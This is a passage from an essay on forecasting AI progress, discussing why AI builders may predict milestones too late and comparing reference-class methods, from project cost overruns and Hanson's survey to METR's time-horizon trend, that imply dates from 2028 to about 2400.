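Naam's comparison shows how someone could predict METR's measure correctly, or even too cautiously, and still expect AI to take over real research much too soon. It doesn't show that the forecasts of the measure were too early, since they were forecasts of performance on METR's tasks. METR's November update included some of the less tidy work found in real research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a task in which AI systems designed new evaluations for METR to use. METR's researchers scored the designs and found none of them useful.

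## Why people who build the systems can predict too late

METR's staff work with the time horizon every day, yet they probably forecast its growth too late. The planning fallacy makes forecasts too early, so it can't explain that error, but four other processes could. Engineers may give too much weight to the failures they see daily. They may extrapolate from the part they work on and miss other people's improvements. They may also assume that progress depends on today's method succeeding, or project linear growth when growth compounds.

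### Daily failures

Engineers have to spend most of their attention on whatever is broken. Suppose an AI system gets 90 of 100 tasks right, and an engineer needs one minute to check each success and 30 minutes to repair each failure. The successes take 90 minutes and the failures take 300, so the engineer spends 77% of the time on the 10% of tasks that went wrong. An engineer who then estimates when the system will be reliable may think of a long list of faults and allow time to fix each one separately. That date will be too late if a single change, such as a better underlying model, removes many faults at once.

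Wilbur Wright may have made this mistake about his own work. In 1908 he recalled telling his brother Orville in 1901 that "man would not fly for 50 years", a remark quoted in Business Jet Traveler's *5 Bad Past Predictions about Aviation*. Their glider had produced much less lift than they expected in the summer of 1901. They made their first powered flights on December 17, 1903. By October 1905, according to American Heritage's *How Wilbur Wright Taught Europe to Fly*, they had an airplane that could turn, circle and stay up for half an hour.

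The forecast was about 48 years too late, and Wilbur helped to prove it wrong. The planning fallacy would have led him to predict a date that was too early. But the evidence is a single remark that he recalled seven years later, when his success had made it a good story, and he may have been expressing disappointment more than making a forecast.

METR's 2025 experiment gives this explanation little support, because the developers saw AI tools make mistakes in their own code for months and still overrated them.

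### Progress in other parts of the system

A forecaster can correctly predict progress in their own part of a technology and still underestimate progress in the whole. The engineer Andrej Karpathy, who helped found OpenAI and later led Tesla's work on self-driving cars, described an experiment in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Karpathy had rebuilt a 1989 neural network that read handwritten digits, then halved its error rate by applying 33 years of newer algorithms. To reduce the errors further, he had to use ten times as much training data and train the network for much longer. He concluded that algorithms, data, hardware and software had all mattered about equally.

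Suppose that better algorithms, more data and faster hardware each double a system's performance every five years, and that their effects multiply. Performance then rises eightfold in five years and 64-fold in ten. A specialist who counted only the improvement in algorithms would expect the 64-fold gain to take 30 years. This specialist overlooks other people's work, as does a researcher who forgets that other teams are trying to reach the same milestone.

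Robin Hanson extrapolated from progress in researchers' own subfields and got a wait of centuries. But researchers who named a date themselves gave much earlier ones, so most of them were apparently not just extending the progress of their own subfield.

### Other methods

Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus, was right that the method he knew wouldn't produce useful power, but wrong to dismiss atomic power altogether. On September 11, 1933, he reviewed research on turning one element into another. According to *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), a report in the journal *Nature*, he warned people who hoped to get power this way that their expectations were "the merest moonshine". Physicists at the time changed atoms mainly by firing charged particles at them. Most of the particles missed, so the equipment used far more energy than the reactions released, and nobody has built a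 power station that works this way.

The same report describes the neutron as a very powerful tool for research. Neutrons have no electric charge, so nuclei don't repel them. If a neutron splits a nucleus and the nucleus releases more neutrons, the reaction can keep itself going. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of this kind of chain reaction that autumn, while walking through London and puzzling over Rutherford's remark. A team in Chicago produced the first one, using uranium, in December 1942.

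Rutherford gave no date, so nobody can say how many years late he was. In another version of the remark, he said only that atomic power was impossible with the means and knowledge of the time, which was true. His listeners would have been wrong to conclude that nobody would find other means.

People who wrote programs to play Go, a board game with far more possible positions than chess, also expected to win by improving their existing method. Chess programs judge a position partly by adding up the value of the pieces. Nobody knew how to judge a Go position well, so Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto (2014) recommended skipping that step in *Go-bot, go*. Their program played many random games from a position to the end and counted the wins. If it won 73% of the random games after move A and only 54% of those after move B, A was probably the better move.

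When Schaeffer and colleagues published their article in July 2014, the best Go program had beaten a top professional on the full board only with a four-stone head start. They wrote that progress had slowed in the past few years, but they still believed programs would "eventually" match the best humans if researchers kept refining the random search and added a little knowledge of the game.

Fifteen months later AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. AlphaGo used neural networks to estimate who was winning from any position, the step the 2014 article had recommended skipping. Scientific American's *Computer Beats Go Champion for First Time* reports that many people had expected such a win to take at least another ten years, and the Go programmer David Fotland called the leap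 "completely unexpected". In a Wired interview that Guess quotes, Rémi Coulom, who wrote what had been the strongest program, said it had happened faster than he thought.

AlphaGo also used a form of the tree search that the Go programmers had developed, so their method was part of the solution. They had missed an advance in neural networks by other researchers. The people who were surprised had built rival programs, while DeepMind's own team knew the result three months before announcing it. The case is weaker evidence of late forecasts than people often suggest, because the 2014 article names no year and the ten-year figure comes from journalists' summaries of what "many" people thought.

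People who rely on today's method can also predict too early, as the Japanese experts did when they counted on amorphous silicon solar cells.

### Growth that compounds

Suppose an AI system's time horizon has grown from 2.5 hours to 5 hours in six months. If it keeps doubling at that rate, it will reach 40 hours in a year and a half. Someone who instead assumes it will gain another 2.5 hours every six months will expect that to take seven years.

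Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, tested how well people estimate this kind of growth. In March 2020 they told 227 Swiss university students that a country had 974 cases of an infectious disease, and asked them to estimate, without a calculator, how many it would have after 30 days. They told half the students the daily percentage growth in cases, and the other half how many days cases took to double.

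| | Slow growth | Fast growth |
|---|---|---|
| Daily growth rate | 9% | 26% |
| Doubling time | 8 days | 3 days |
| Correct answer | about 13,000 | about 1,000,000 |
| Straight-line answer | about 3,600 | about 8,600 |
| Median answer, given the growth rate | 5,000 | 15,000 |
| Median answer, given the doubling time | 15,000 | 256,000 |
| Answers too low, given the growth rate | 65% | 90% |
| Answers too low, given the doubling time | 41% | 67% |

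The straight-line answer adds the first day's increase again on each of the 30 days. One model of the bias treats a person's answer as a mixture of the two calculations:

answer = *a* × (compound answer) + (1 − *a*) × (straight-line answer)

Someone with *a* = 1 accounts for compounding correctly, and someone with *a* = 0 ignores it. For students who knew the growth rate, the median answer gives *a* ≈ 0.15 for slow growth and *a* ≈ 0.006 for fast growth, so they allowed for hardly any compounding when it mattered most. Knowing the doubling time raised *a* for fast growth to about 0.25.

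When Schonger and Sele asked the students how the others had done, 83% of those given growth rates and 91% of those given doubling times said that most people's answers would be too low. Believing that most people make this error evidently did not stop the students from making it, just as knowing that projects run late did not stop the thesis students from underestimating how long their own would take.

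People estimate exponential growth better when they work through it in stages. Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020), in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, told Americans that coronavirus cases were doubling every three days and asked for the number 15 days later. People who first estimated each three-day step gave final answers 173% higher than people who estimated the final number directly. In another experiment, people guessed the number of cases on each of the past five days. Their guesses rose in almost a straight line, and they underestimated the growth by 45.7%.

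AI researchers know much more mathematics than most of these participants, but that may not fully protect them. Lammers and colleagues cite earlier studies that found the bias in people with mathematical training and in people with relevant experience. However, researchers usually plot AI trends on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal multiples. *Is my visualization better than yours?* describes an experiment in which people underestimated growth on an ordinary graph but overestimated it on a logarithmic one.

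Recent forecasters of AI seem to have allowed for compounding. Cotra based her January forecast on a time horizon that had been doubling a little less than twice a year. That rate implied somewhat under 20 hours by December, and she raised her median to 24 in case the trend had sped up. Her forecast was still too low because the doubling time had shortened. Todd made a similar mistake in early 2025, when his forecasts often fell halfway between an older trend and a newer, faster one.

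Todd also admits to an error closer to the Swiss students'. He hadn't fully appreciated that the same amount of progress that raises a test score from 2% to 4% may later raise it from 10% to 20%, rather than to 12%. He forecast that AI would score 23% on a programming test called LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2026, which was well above most people's forecasts. AI reached 53% a year before that date.

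### Karpathy's decade of agents

In October 2025 people in the AI industry were calling 2025 the year of agents, meaning AI systems that carry out whole tasks by themselves. Karpathy told Patel that it would be the decade of agents, by which he meant agents that a company could use like an employee or an intern. He said existing agents weren't intelligent enough, couldn't use a computer properly and didn't remember what people told them. He thought these problems would take about ten years to solve.

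Karpathy had just finished nanochat, a program of about 8,000 lines that covers every step of building a small chatbot, and had found coding agents of little use for it. For example, he had written his own method for coordinating eight processors, and the agents kept trying to replace it with the standard one. Patel remarked that this mattered for whether AI would soon automate AI research, and Karpathy agreed that it was why he expected progress to take longer.

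Karpathy's own work changed within two months. In November he wrote about 80% of his code by hand, and in December agents wrote about 80% of it, according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* (2026). In February Willison (2026) quoted him as saying that coding agents "basically didn’t work before December and basically work since". He said an agent had built a video analysis tool in 30 minutes, which would have taken him a weekend three months earlier. By March he had almost stopped writing code himself, and in May he joined Anthropic, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Karpathy：全球见过AI真实能力的，只有5000人* (2026).

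Karpathy's forecast seems to have given too much weight to daily failures. Ten years already looks far too long for programming, but that is only one of the jobs an employee might do. His estimate for an agent that could replace an employee in any office job runs until 2035 and could still prove right. He doesn't withdraw it in any of these later remarks, and in January he still compared the agents' mistakes to those of a hasty junior developer and advised people to watch them closely.

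Karpathy said he also based the estimate on intuition from about 15 years in AI, during which he had often heard reputable people predict that progress would come sooner than it did. He had made the same mistake himself at OpenAI, where he worked on agents that used a keyboard and mouse. He now thinks that project started years too early, because such agents first needed the language models that came later. Someone with that history might overcorrect and predict progress too late.

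He was also less of an insider than his career suggests. In October 2025 he was running an education company and using AI tools that anyone could buy. A year later, he guessed that only about 5,000 people had access to the strongest systems inside AI laboratories, while about 20 million used the best public ones for complex projects. If that is roughly right, most engineers who build with AI base their forecasts on systems the laboratories have already surpassed.

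Ege Erdil, another AI researcher, still gives a late date after a year of fast progress. In November, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) put Erdil's median date for full automation at 2040. Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an explosive speed-up will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo, the other participant, puts that chance above 50% and expects superintelligence in 2027.

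Erdil expects that by next year AI will be able to beat any video game sold on Steam and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed, so he doesn't seem to be dwelling on the failures of current systems. He apparently thinks that full automation requires much more than these abilities, and nobody can yet say whether 2040 is too late a forecast.

### Self-driving cars and the choice of examples

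The cases of flight, atomic power and Go all involve a success that surprised people. Experts won't have predicted a success that surprised them, so collecting such cases can't show that experts usually predict too late. Engineers who correctly said that something would take decades rarely appear in lists of bad predictions.

The list that quotes Wilbur Wright also includes people who weren't building aeroplanes. Lord Kelvin said in 1895 that heavier-than-air flying machines were impossible, and a New York Times editorial in 1903 suggested that developing one might take between one million and ten million years. Wright's forecast of fifty years was far too long, but it was the closest of the three.

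Self-driving cars are a strong example of justified caution. Karpathy describes their development as a "march of nines", in which going from 90% to 99% reliability takes as much work as going from 99% to 99.9%. He says the team got through two or three nines in his five years at Tesla.

Patel mentioned that a human driver makes a mistake about once every 400,000 miles. A car that matched this would drive 99.99975% of its miles without a mistake, which is between five and six nines. If each nine takes the same amount of work, the developers of a car that drives 90% of its miles without a mistake have done less than a fifth of the work, although a passenger whose ride went well might think the car was nearly finished.

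Karpathy said in October 2025 that self-driving was still "nowhere near done". The companies had few cars, each one was expensive, and he suspected that remote staff helped more than passengers realised. He admitted that he didn't know the details of Waymo, which runs the best-known driverless taxis, and he had led a competitor's programme. But his standard was a world in which people no longer need a driving licence, and that is still a long way off at the end of 2026. Driverless taxis carry paying passengers in a number of cities, but people still do nearly all other driving.

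A correct forecast would have put the first driverless taxi ride much earlier than the widespread use of driverless taxis. Caution about reliability would have misled people about flight and Go because early successes in those fields didn't require a system that worked 99.999% of the time. The longest of the Wrights' flights on the first day lasted 59 seconds, and AlphaGo needed to win only a few games.

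AI agents fall somewhere in between. Karpathy argued that software needs many nines of reliability too, because a bad error in an important program can do great damage. Patel replied that AI models already have much of the general understanding that car companies had to build from nothing, and that copying software costs far less than building another car. Karpathy granted that software is much easier to change than anything physical. His experience two months later suggests another difference. He could hand most of his programming to agents that still made mistakes because he checked their work, whereas a passenger asleep in a driverless taxi can't check the driving.

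### Records that could show a tendency

To test whether builders tend to predict too late, somebody would have to choose a mix of slow and fast milestones before knowing which ones AI would reach. People who build AI systems, researchers who study them and outsiders would then answer the same questions at the same time. The scoring would have to wait until nearly all the predicted dates had passed.

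Such a study could also separate the four processes. If daily failures make engineers predict too late, those who repair a system should give later dates than equally knowledgeable colleagues who don't. If engineers overlook progress elsewhere, showing them results from other parts of the field should make their dates earlier. Asking them to name methods that might replace today's would test whether their forecasts rely too heavily on current methods, and asking for estimates in stages would test whether they underestimate compounding.

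*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) calls for frequent tournaments on milestones 6 to 24 months away, partly to learn which types of forecaster do best. It also describes an experiment that the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023, in which AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on tests such as MATH. The best-calibrated forecasts came from Steinhardt, who used his knowledge of machine learning, and from the public forecasting site Metaculus. Superforecasters on another site, Hypermind, underestimated the results most. Specialists also came closer than generalists on the AI questions in the 2022 tournament.

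These records show that many people expected AI progress to come later than it did, but they don't show that building AI made their forecasts later. The specialists' forecasts were generally less late than the generalists', and most of the specialists were probably not building the leading systems. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel comes closer to a design that could test this, but many of its questions have end dates in 2030 or later.

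## Correcting forecasts with reference classes

Nobody knows yet whether building AI leads people to forecast later dates, so it is hard to correct a researcher's forecast by working out what biased it. Reference-class forecasting doesn't require knowing the cause of the bias. The forecaster looks up how similar cases turned out and moves the new estimate towards those outcomes. *The Oxford Olympics Study 2016* (2016) quotes Kahneman's view that this is "the single most important piece of advice" for making forecasts more accurate. But the method needs finished cases that resemble the new one, and human-level AI has no obvious ones. The available substitutes give dates from 2028 to about 2400.

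### From a class to a corrected estimate

Kahneman and Tversky set out the procedure in 1977. The forecaster chooses a class of similar cases and finds out how their outcomes varied. Next comes an ordinary estimate for the case at hand, and a judgement of how well such estimates have tracked outcomes in the past. The forecaster then moves the estimate towards the class average:

corrected estimate = class average + *r* × (estimate − class average)

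Here *r* is the correlation between past estimates and outcomes. Suppose a team expects its project to take 5 years, similar projects took 9 years on average, and *r* is 0.3:

9 + 0.3 × (5 − 9) = 7.8 years

The team could keep its forecast of 5 years if the estimates had tracked outcomes perfectly (*r* = 1), but should predict 9 years if they had had no predictive value (*r* = 0).

Few people have the records to calculate *r*. Kahneman and Tversky suggest asking the forecaster how often they could tell which of two cases would come out higher. If that proportion is *p*, then *r* is roughly 2*p* − 1, so someone who would be right about 65% of pairs has an *r* of about 0.3. Under standard assumptions, the range of likely outcomes for one case is √(1 − *r*²) times as wide as the range for the class, which is about 95% as wide when *r* is 0.3.

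The formula doesn't fully correct the planning fallacy. It moves extreme estimates toward the class average, but it assumes that estimates are right on average. The thesis students predicted 33.9 days on average and took 55.5, and the correlation between predicted and actual times was 0.77. For a student who predicted exactly 33.9 days, the formula gives 55.5 + 0.77 × (33.9 − 55.5), or about 39 days, but students with typical forecasts took much longer than that. To remove optimism that the whole class shares, the forecaster has to compare the new estimate with the class's average estimate instead of its average outcome. If the other teams in the first example had also expected to take 5 years, 5 would be a typical estimate, and the corrected forecast would be the full 9 years.

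A simpler way to correct a forecast is to record how far each past project overran its own estimate. Kahneman and Tversky noticed that projects too different to compare in months or dollars may still be comparable in their percentage overruns, which depend on how realistic the planners were.

### Overruns in 11,011 projects

Bent Flyvbjerg has spent decades collecting data on such overruns. *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou, 2026) compares the final cost of 11,011 projects, adjusted for inflation, with the estimate made at the final decision to invest. The table shows some of the paper's 23 project types.

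| Project type | Projects | Average cost overrun | Share that overran by more than 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 41 | 1% | 2% |
| Roads | 2,086 | 15% | 10% |
| Rail | 372 | 39% | 27% |
| IT | 5,360 | 73% | 18% |
| Hydroelectric dams | 300 | 75% | 37% |
| Nuclear power | 196 | 120% | 55% |
| Olympic Games | 21 | 157% | 76% |
| Nuclear waste storage | 25 | 233% | 52% |

IT projects and dams have almost the same average cost overrun, but only half as many IT projects overran by more than 50%. A few extreme cases raise the IT average. Percival's *When IT Projects Go Wild* summarises a related paper in which only about 41% of the IT projects went over budget. Those that overran by more than 50% had an average overrun of 453%. For the overall average to be 73%, the remaining projects must have come in about 12% under budget on average.

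In *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns*, Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2022) found that the median IT project finished on budget. The largest overrun was on a small software customisation job that was budgeted at $1,500 and cost $425,000. They suggest that the parts of an IT system are so interdependent that one fault can set off a chain of others, and their simulation of this process produced similarly extreme overruns.

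A planner who adjusts for the median IT project would therefore add nothing to the budget, while one who adjusts for the average would add 73%. Even the average may be unreliable. In the 2022 analysis, extreme overruns were just rare enough for the average to stabilise as more projects were added. *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* (2025) concluded instead that the distribution has no finite average. Any actual list of projects would still have an average, but it would keep jumping upwards as new extreme overruns were added. Kahneman and Tversky's formula uses a class average, which may not be stable for the type of project that most resembles AI development.

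These figures are also for costs, while AI forecasts are about dates. The National Infrastructure Commission's *Technical annex OGP nuclear power reference classes* gives average cost overruns and delays for two common kinds of nuclear reactor. One kind went over budget by 95% and the other by 179%, but their delays were nearly the same, at 61% and 63%. Someone who used the cost overruns to predict the delays would have expected the delays to differ much more.

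The sample has gaps too. For the 2022 study, Flyvbjerg and colleagues asked 367 firms for data, and 29 agreed. Firms that keep good records and share them probably manage projects better than most. The study also left out cancelled projects, which is a serious omission for anyone estimating a date. About 40% of the curriculum teams that Seymour Fox remembered never finished. Using only the teams that did finish, Kahneman could have predicted a delay, but he would have had no warning that the book might never appear.

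In 2018 Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui challenged the data more directly, arguing that much of what Flyvbjerg's earlier work on transport projects counts as overrun comes from changes to a project's scope after an early budget. Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2018) replied in *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun*. Part of the dispute is about which budget to start from. Flyvbjerg uses the one that decision makers saw when they committed the money, because he wants to know whether it misled them. Starting from the later contract budget would usually give a smaller overrun. Both can be correct measurements, but a forecaster has to apply the overrun to an estimate made at the same stage as the estimates in the reference class.

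### What governments do with the method

Britain's Department for Transport issued guidance on the method in 2004, and planners in the Netherlands, Denmark, Switzerland and Hong Kong have used it since. They usually take the correction from the distribution of overruns in the reference class, according to how much risk they will accept. For Switzerland's planned nuclear waste store, analysts used about 200 earlier projects. Half had overrun their schedules by more than 40%, and a fifth by more than 104%. A ten-year plan would therefore need to allow 14 years for an even chance of finishing on time, and more than 20 years for an 80% chance.

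An early British case shows how far such a correction can fall short. In 2004 planners expected a tram line in Edinburgh to cost £320 million, including a reserve for unexpected costs. Consultants applied the new guidance and estimated that a budget of £400 million would have an 80% chance of being enough. They warned that even this was probably too low, because the project was still at an early stage. The trams started running in 2014, three years late, at a cost of about £628 million in 2004 prices. The comparison is rough because the route had changed by then, but the correction made up only about a quarter of the difference between the planners' estimate and the final cost.

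One tram line can't show whether the method works, and direct tests are scarce. Kahneman and Tversky admitted in 1977 that nobody had systematically evaluated their procedure. *Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) states that reference-class forecasts have proven more accurate than conventional ones, and cites the American Planning Association's 2005 endorsement. But the association relied on a study by Flyvbjerg, who developed the method for planners, and two colleagues. In a convincing test, independent researchers would forecast the same new projects with and without the method, then compare both sets of forecasts with the results.

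The best evidence comes from other fields. A simple base rate predicted the closing dates of clinical trials far better than the scientists running them did, and simple cost models made better forecasts than energy experts. These methods relied on data from many similar past cases or a long series of past costs.

### Projects that seem to have no class

*Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* (2019) suggests starting with at least 20 to 30 past projects. A broad class has plenty of cases, but many differ from the new project, while a narrow class may be too small. *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (2017) explains that Hong Kong's road planners had data on 25 projects when they built their class. They dropped the projects that started before 1993 because they found that estimates had become more accurate after the government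 changed its estimating method that year.

People disagree about what to do when nothing similar exists. *Why are Megaprojects, Including Nuclear Power Plants, Delivered Overbudget and Late?* (2018) holds that the method doesn't apply to radically different reactor designs. Flyvbjerg once thought the same about dismantling nuclear plants, which hardly anyone had done. *The Uniqueness Trap* (Flyvbjerg et al., 2025) reports that a Swedish official suggested using Flyvbjerg's figures for roads, bridges, tunnels and railways as a minimum. The government could start collecting money from the nuclear industry on that basis and raise the amount as it learned more.

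Managers are often wrong to think their projects are unique. In a sample of more than 1,300 IT projects, Flyvbjerg and colleagues found no correlation between how unusual a project was and how unusual its managers thought it was. Projects whose managers thought them unique did worse. This is a reason to distrust AI researchers who say nothing in the past resembles their work. But the Swedish solution depended on knowing that dismantling a reactor would be riskier than building a road. For AI, nobody can say in advance whether a substitute class will give a date that is too early or too late.

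### Robin Hanson's question about past progress

Hanson's question about how far researchers' own subfields had come in twenty years was an attempt at an outside view. In *AI Progress Estimate*, Hanson, a former AI researcher, describes how it came up in 2012 at a conference on probability in AI. He guessed 5–10% of the way to human abilities, and a few other veterans there roughly agreed and saw no acceleration. At a constant pace, the whole distance would take

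20 / 0.10 = 200 years, or 20 / 0.05 = 400 years

Direct questions had typically given 30 or 40 years.

Hanson kept collecting answers until 2017, and AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014) shows that they varied a lot. Aaron Dollar thought that robotic grasping had come less than 1% of the way to human level in twenty years, while Claire Cardie gave 20% for natural language processing. In 2013 Boi Faltings said that programs for constraint satisfaction problems, such as fitting classes into a timetable, had passed human level twenty years earlier. Two years later Francesca Rossi gave 10% for constraint reasoning, a closely related field, so she and Faltings almost certainly meant different things by human level.

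Grace listed several explanations for the gap besides the inside view, Hanson's small sample and the possibility that a few fast subfields would be enough. Different people may be willing to answer each question, and either question might be too hard for anyone to answer meaningfully. People might also expect progress to compound steadily without thinking of that as acceleration, or they might have good reasons to expect it to speed up.

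A larger survey makes the inside view a less likely explanation. In 2016 more than 100 machine-learning researchers estimated how far their areas had come since they started working in them. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* used these estimates to calculate how much time would remain from 2020 if progress continued at a constant pace. The median was 36 years, compared with 372 for Hanson's answers. Direct questions about the date in the same survey also gave a median of 36 years from 2020, so, as in the 2023 survey, they did not produce earlier dates.

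The length of a researcher's career made a big difference, however.

| Time in the subfield | Responses | Years from 2020 at a constant pace |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 10 years | 69 | 24 |
| 10 years or more | 38 | 86 |
| 20 years or more | 8 | 142 |

Hanson had asked only people with about twenty years' experience, which explains part of the gap. The newcomers may have been too easily impressed. But 67% of the respondents said that progress had sped up, and if it had, the newcomers would have given higher rates simply because they had seen only the fast years. Among Hanson's later respondents, Henry Kautz saw a clear acceleration in language over the previous five years in 2016, and Jeff Legault saw one in robotics.

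The constant-pace assumption matters so much because the first 5% of the distance can take a large part of the total time. Suppose an ability doubles every four years and has reached 5% of human level. It needs about 4.3 more doublings to reach human level (2^4.3 ≈ 20), which would take about 17 years. At a constant pace of 5% every 20 years, it would need 380 years.

The computing power available to AI researchers grew about 1,000-fold in the twenty years before Hanson's survey. If 372 more years of progress at the same pace required computing power to keep growing at that rate, researchers would end up with about 10^56 times as much. That is more than physics allows, so either the pace of progress would have to change or it can't depend on growing computing power in this way.

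Progress through 2026 has not kept a constant pace. At Cardie's rate, language processing would have reached human level in about 2093, but AI was writing good school essays by about 2023. Robotics has moved more slowly, but Dollar's figure implies a wait of about two thousand years, which now seems far too long. The pace could still fall, because companies can't multiply their spending on computing power indefinitely. If progress depends on that growth, extending the pace of the past few years would give dates that are too early.

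### How the choice of class changes the date

People who distrust today's AI forecasts often use earlier ones as the reference class. In 1957 Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, predicted that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years. It took forty, four times as long. Muehlhauser (2016), in a study of past AI forecasts for the foundation Open Philanthropy, quotes the mathematician I. J. Good's 1962 guess that machines would begin to design ever better machines in 1978, 16 years later. It has now been 64 years, so Good was also off by a factor of about four or more. In spring 2026, the expert panel's median date for AGI was 2050, 24 years away. Multiplying that wait by four gives about 2122.

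Muehlhauser found several problems with this class. About 70% of the individual forecasts in one well-known collection came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. Some famous examples are also doubtful. In 1970, *Life* reported that Marvin Minsky had predicted a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years, but Minsky denied having said it. After about 1973, researchers had learned from the early failures and seldom spoke of human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. Hong Kong's planners dropped their older projects for a similar reason. A forecaster who likewise drops the older forecasts and uses the milestone forecasts from 2016, which were about right on average in their first years, would not change the panel's date.

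Hanson has used AI booms as the class. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, the current boom doesn't look different to him from earlier ones. But there are very few of those. Muehlhauser describes one that peaked between 1956 and 1973 and another in the early 1980s. A standard rule for small samples, which the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed, puts the chance of success at

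(past successes + 1) / (past cases + 2)

Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance that the next attempt succeeds as (successes + 1)/(attempts + 2). The two earlier AI booms had no successes, so the rule gives the third a 1/4 chance. The 1980s boom was mostly about commercial programs for narrow tasks, and leaving it out raises the chance to 1/3. Two failures are too few to support a confident estimate for the third attempt.

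In 2021 Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, applied a modified version of Laplace's rule to ambitious research programmes. The original rule would have given AI researchers a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year, which is absurd. Davidson chose a lower starting chance by looking at classes such as ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to develop, and famous mathematical conjectures. His central figure was 1 in 300 for the first year, 1956, with the chance falling a little after each year of failure. After *n* failures, the chance of success in the next *m* years is

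*m* / (299 + *n* + *m*)

By the end of 2020, 65 years had passed without AGI, so the chance of it arriving by the end of 2036 was 16 / 380, or about 4%. The chance would reach 50% around 2400. Davidson also made versions that counted growth in research effort and computing power instead of years. Both have grown rapidly, so these versions raised the central estimate to about 8% by 2036, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%, and to about 20% by 2100.

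Davidson deliberately left out almost everything people know about how AI systems work and what they can do. The calculation uses the fact that nobody had built AGI, but with the same inputs it would give the same probability whether AI had reached today's level or barely improved. It is a useful starting point to which a forecaster then adds evidence. Someone who uses 8% as a forecast today is ignoring five years of that evidence.

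Forecasts that extrapolate recent capability trends use that evidence and give much earlier dates. In November 2026 the leading AI systems could finish tasks of about 40 hours, and this time horizon was doubling every 3.6 months. If human-level AI requires a horizon of a working year, or 2,000 hours, it is 5.6 doublings away and would arrive in the summer of 2028. If each doubling takes seven months, as it did over the longer run, the date is early 2030. Real work may also be harder than test tasks. If human-level AI therefore requires a horizon 33 times as long, the ratio that Naam found for OpenAI, the two dates become early 2030 and early 2033.

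| Class or trend | What it implies for human-level AI |
|---|---|
| Years of AI research since 1956, starting at 1 in 300 | Even chance around 2400 |
| Hanson's answers, constant pace | 2392 |
| Forecasts from the 1950s and 1960s, applied to the panel's 2050 | About 2122 |
| Davidson's combined estimate | 8% by 2036, 20% by 2100 |
| 2016 survey of past progress, constant pace | 2056 |
| 2016 milestone forecasts, applied to the panel's 2050 | 2050 |
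| Time horizon trend, working year required | 2028 to 2033 |

The definitions of human-level AI differ somewhat between these rows, but not enough to explain a spread of nearly four centuries. The trend's dates depend heavily on the assumption that an AI is human-level once it can complete tasks that take a person a working year, but a system could finish year-long software projects and still be unable to run a hospital ward. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* found a narrower spread among methods that people actually use. Prediction markets and models based on computing power gave central dates in the 2030s, while the largest survey of researchers gave 2047.

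Someone who prefers the later dates can point out that most things that look exceptional turn out to be ordinary. Kahneman and Tversky accepted that their procedure would almost never predict an outcome beyond everything in the class. They thought a forecaster who tries to catch the few exceptional cases will wrongly identify many others as exceptional. That is a good reason for a publisher with hundreds of novels to stay close to the average. It is a weaker reason for a government preparing for a single technology, because missing the exception could do far more harm than a false alarm.

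### Kokotajlo's objection to "outside view"

Every row of the table could be called an outside view. Kokotajlo objected to such broad use of the term in *Taboo "Outside View"*, a 2021 LessWrong essay. The term originally meant forecasting from a reference class, but people had also begun to use it for extending trends, deferring to experts or crowds, correcting for a known bias, and distrusting any conclusion that sounds strange. Kokotajlo argued that the shared name gave these other methods the good reputation of reference-class forecasting without justification. He recommended dropping the term and naming the method.

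The objection applies strongly to AI. Someone who says the outside view puts AGI far away might be relying on Hanson's survey, the failure of two AI booms or a feeling that the idea is science fiction. Someone else could take the time horizon trend as the outside view and conclude that AGI is close. The success of base rates in clinical trials can't settle their disagreement, because those forecasts drew on hundreds of similar trials that had already finished.

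The defence of the broad term is that all these methods check a forecast against something other than a detailed story of how events will unfold, and people tend to trust such stories too much. A forecaster who has just imagined a smooth path to AGI may benefit from any of these checks, even a crude one. That is a good reason to use several of them, but it doesn't help anyone choose between an estimate of 2028 and one of 2392.

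When forecasters name their method, readers can look up its record. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat simple rules such as assuming that a trend would continue. This supports extending trends in AI, but only over about three years or less, the periods the tournament has scored so far. It supports a forecast for 2028 better than one for 2033, and it doesn't show whether a system with a one-year horizon would be human-level AI.
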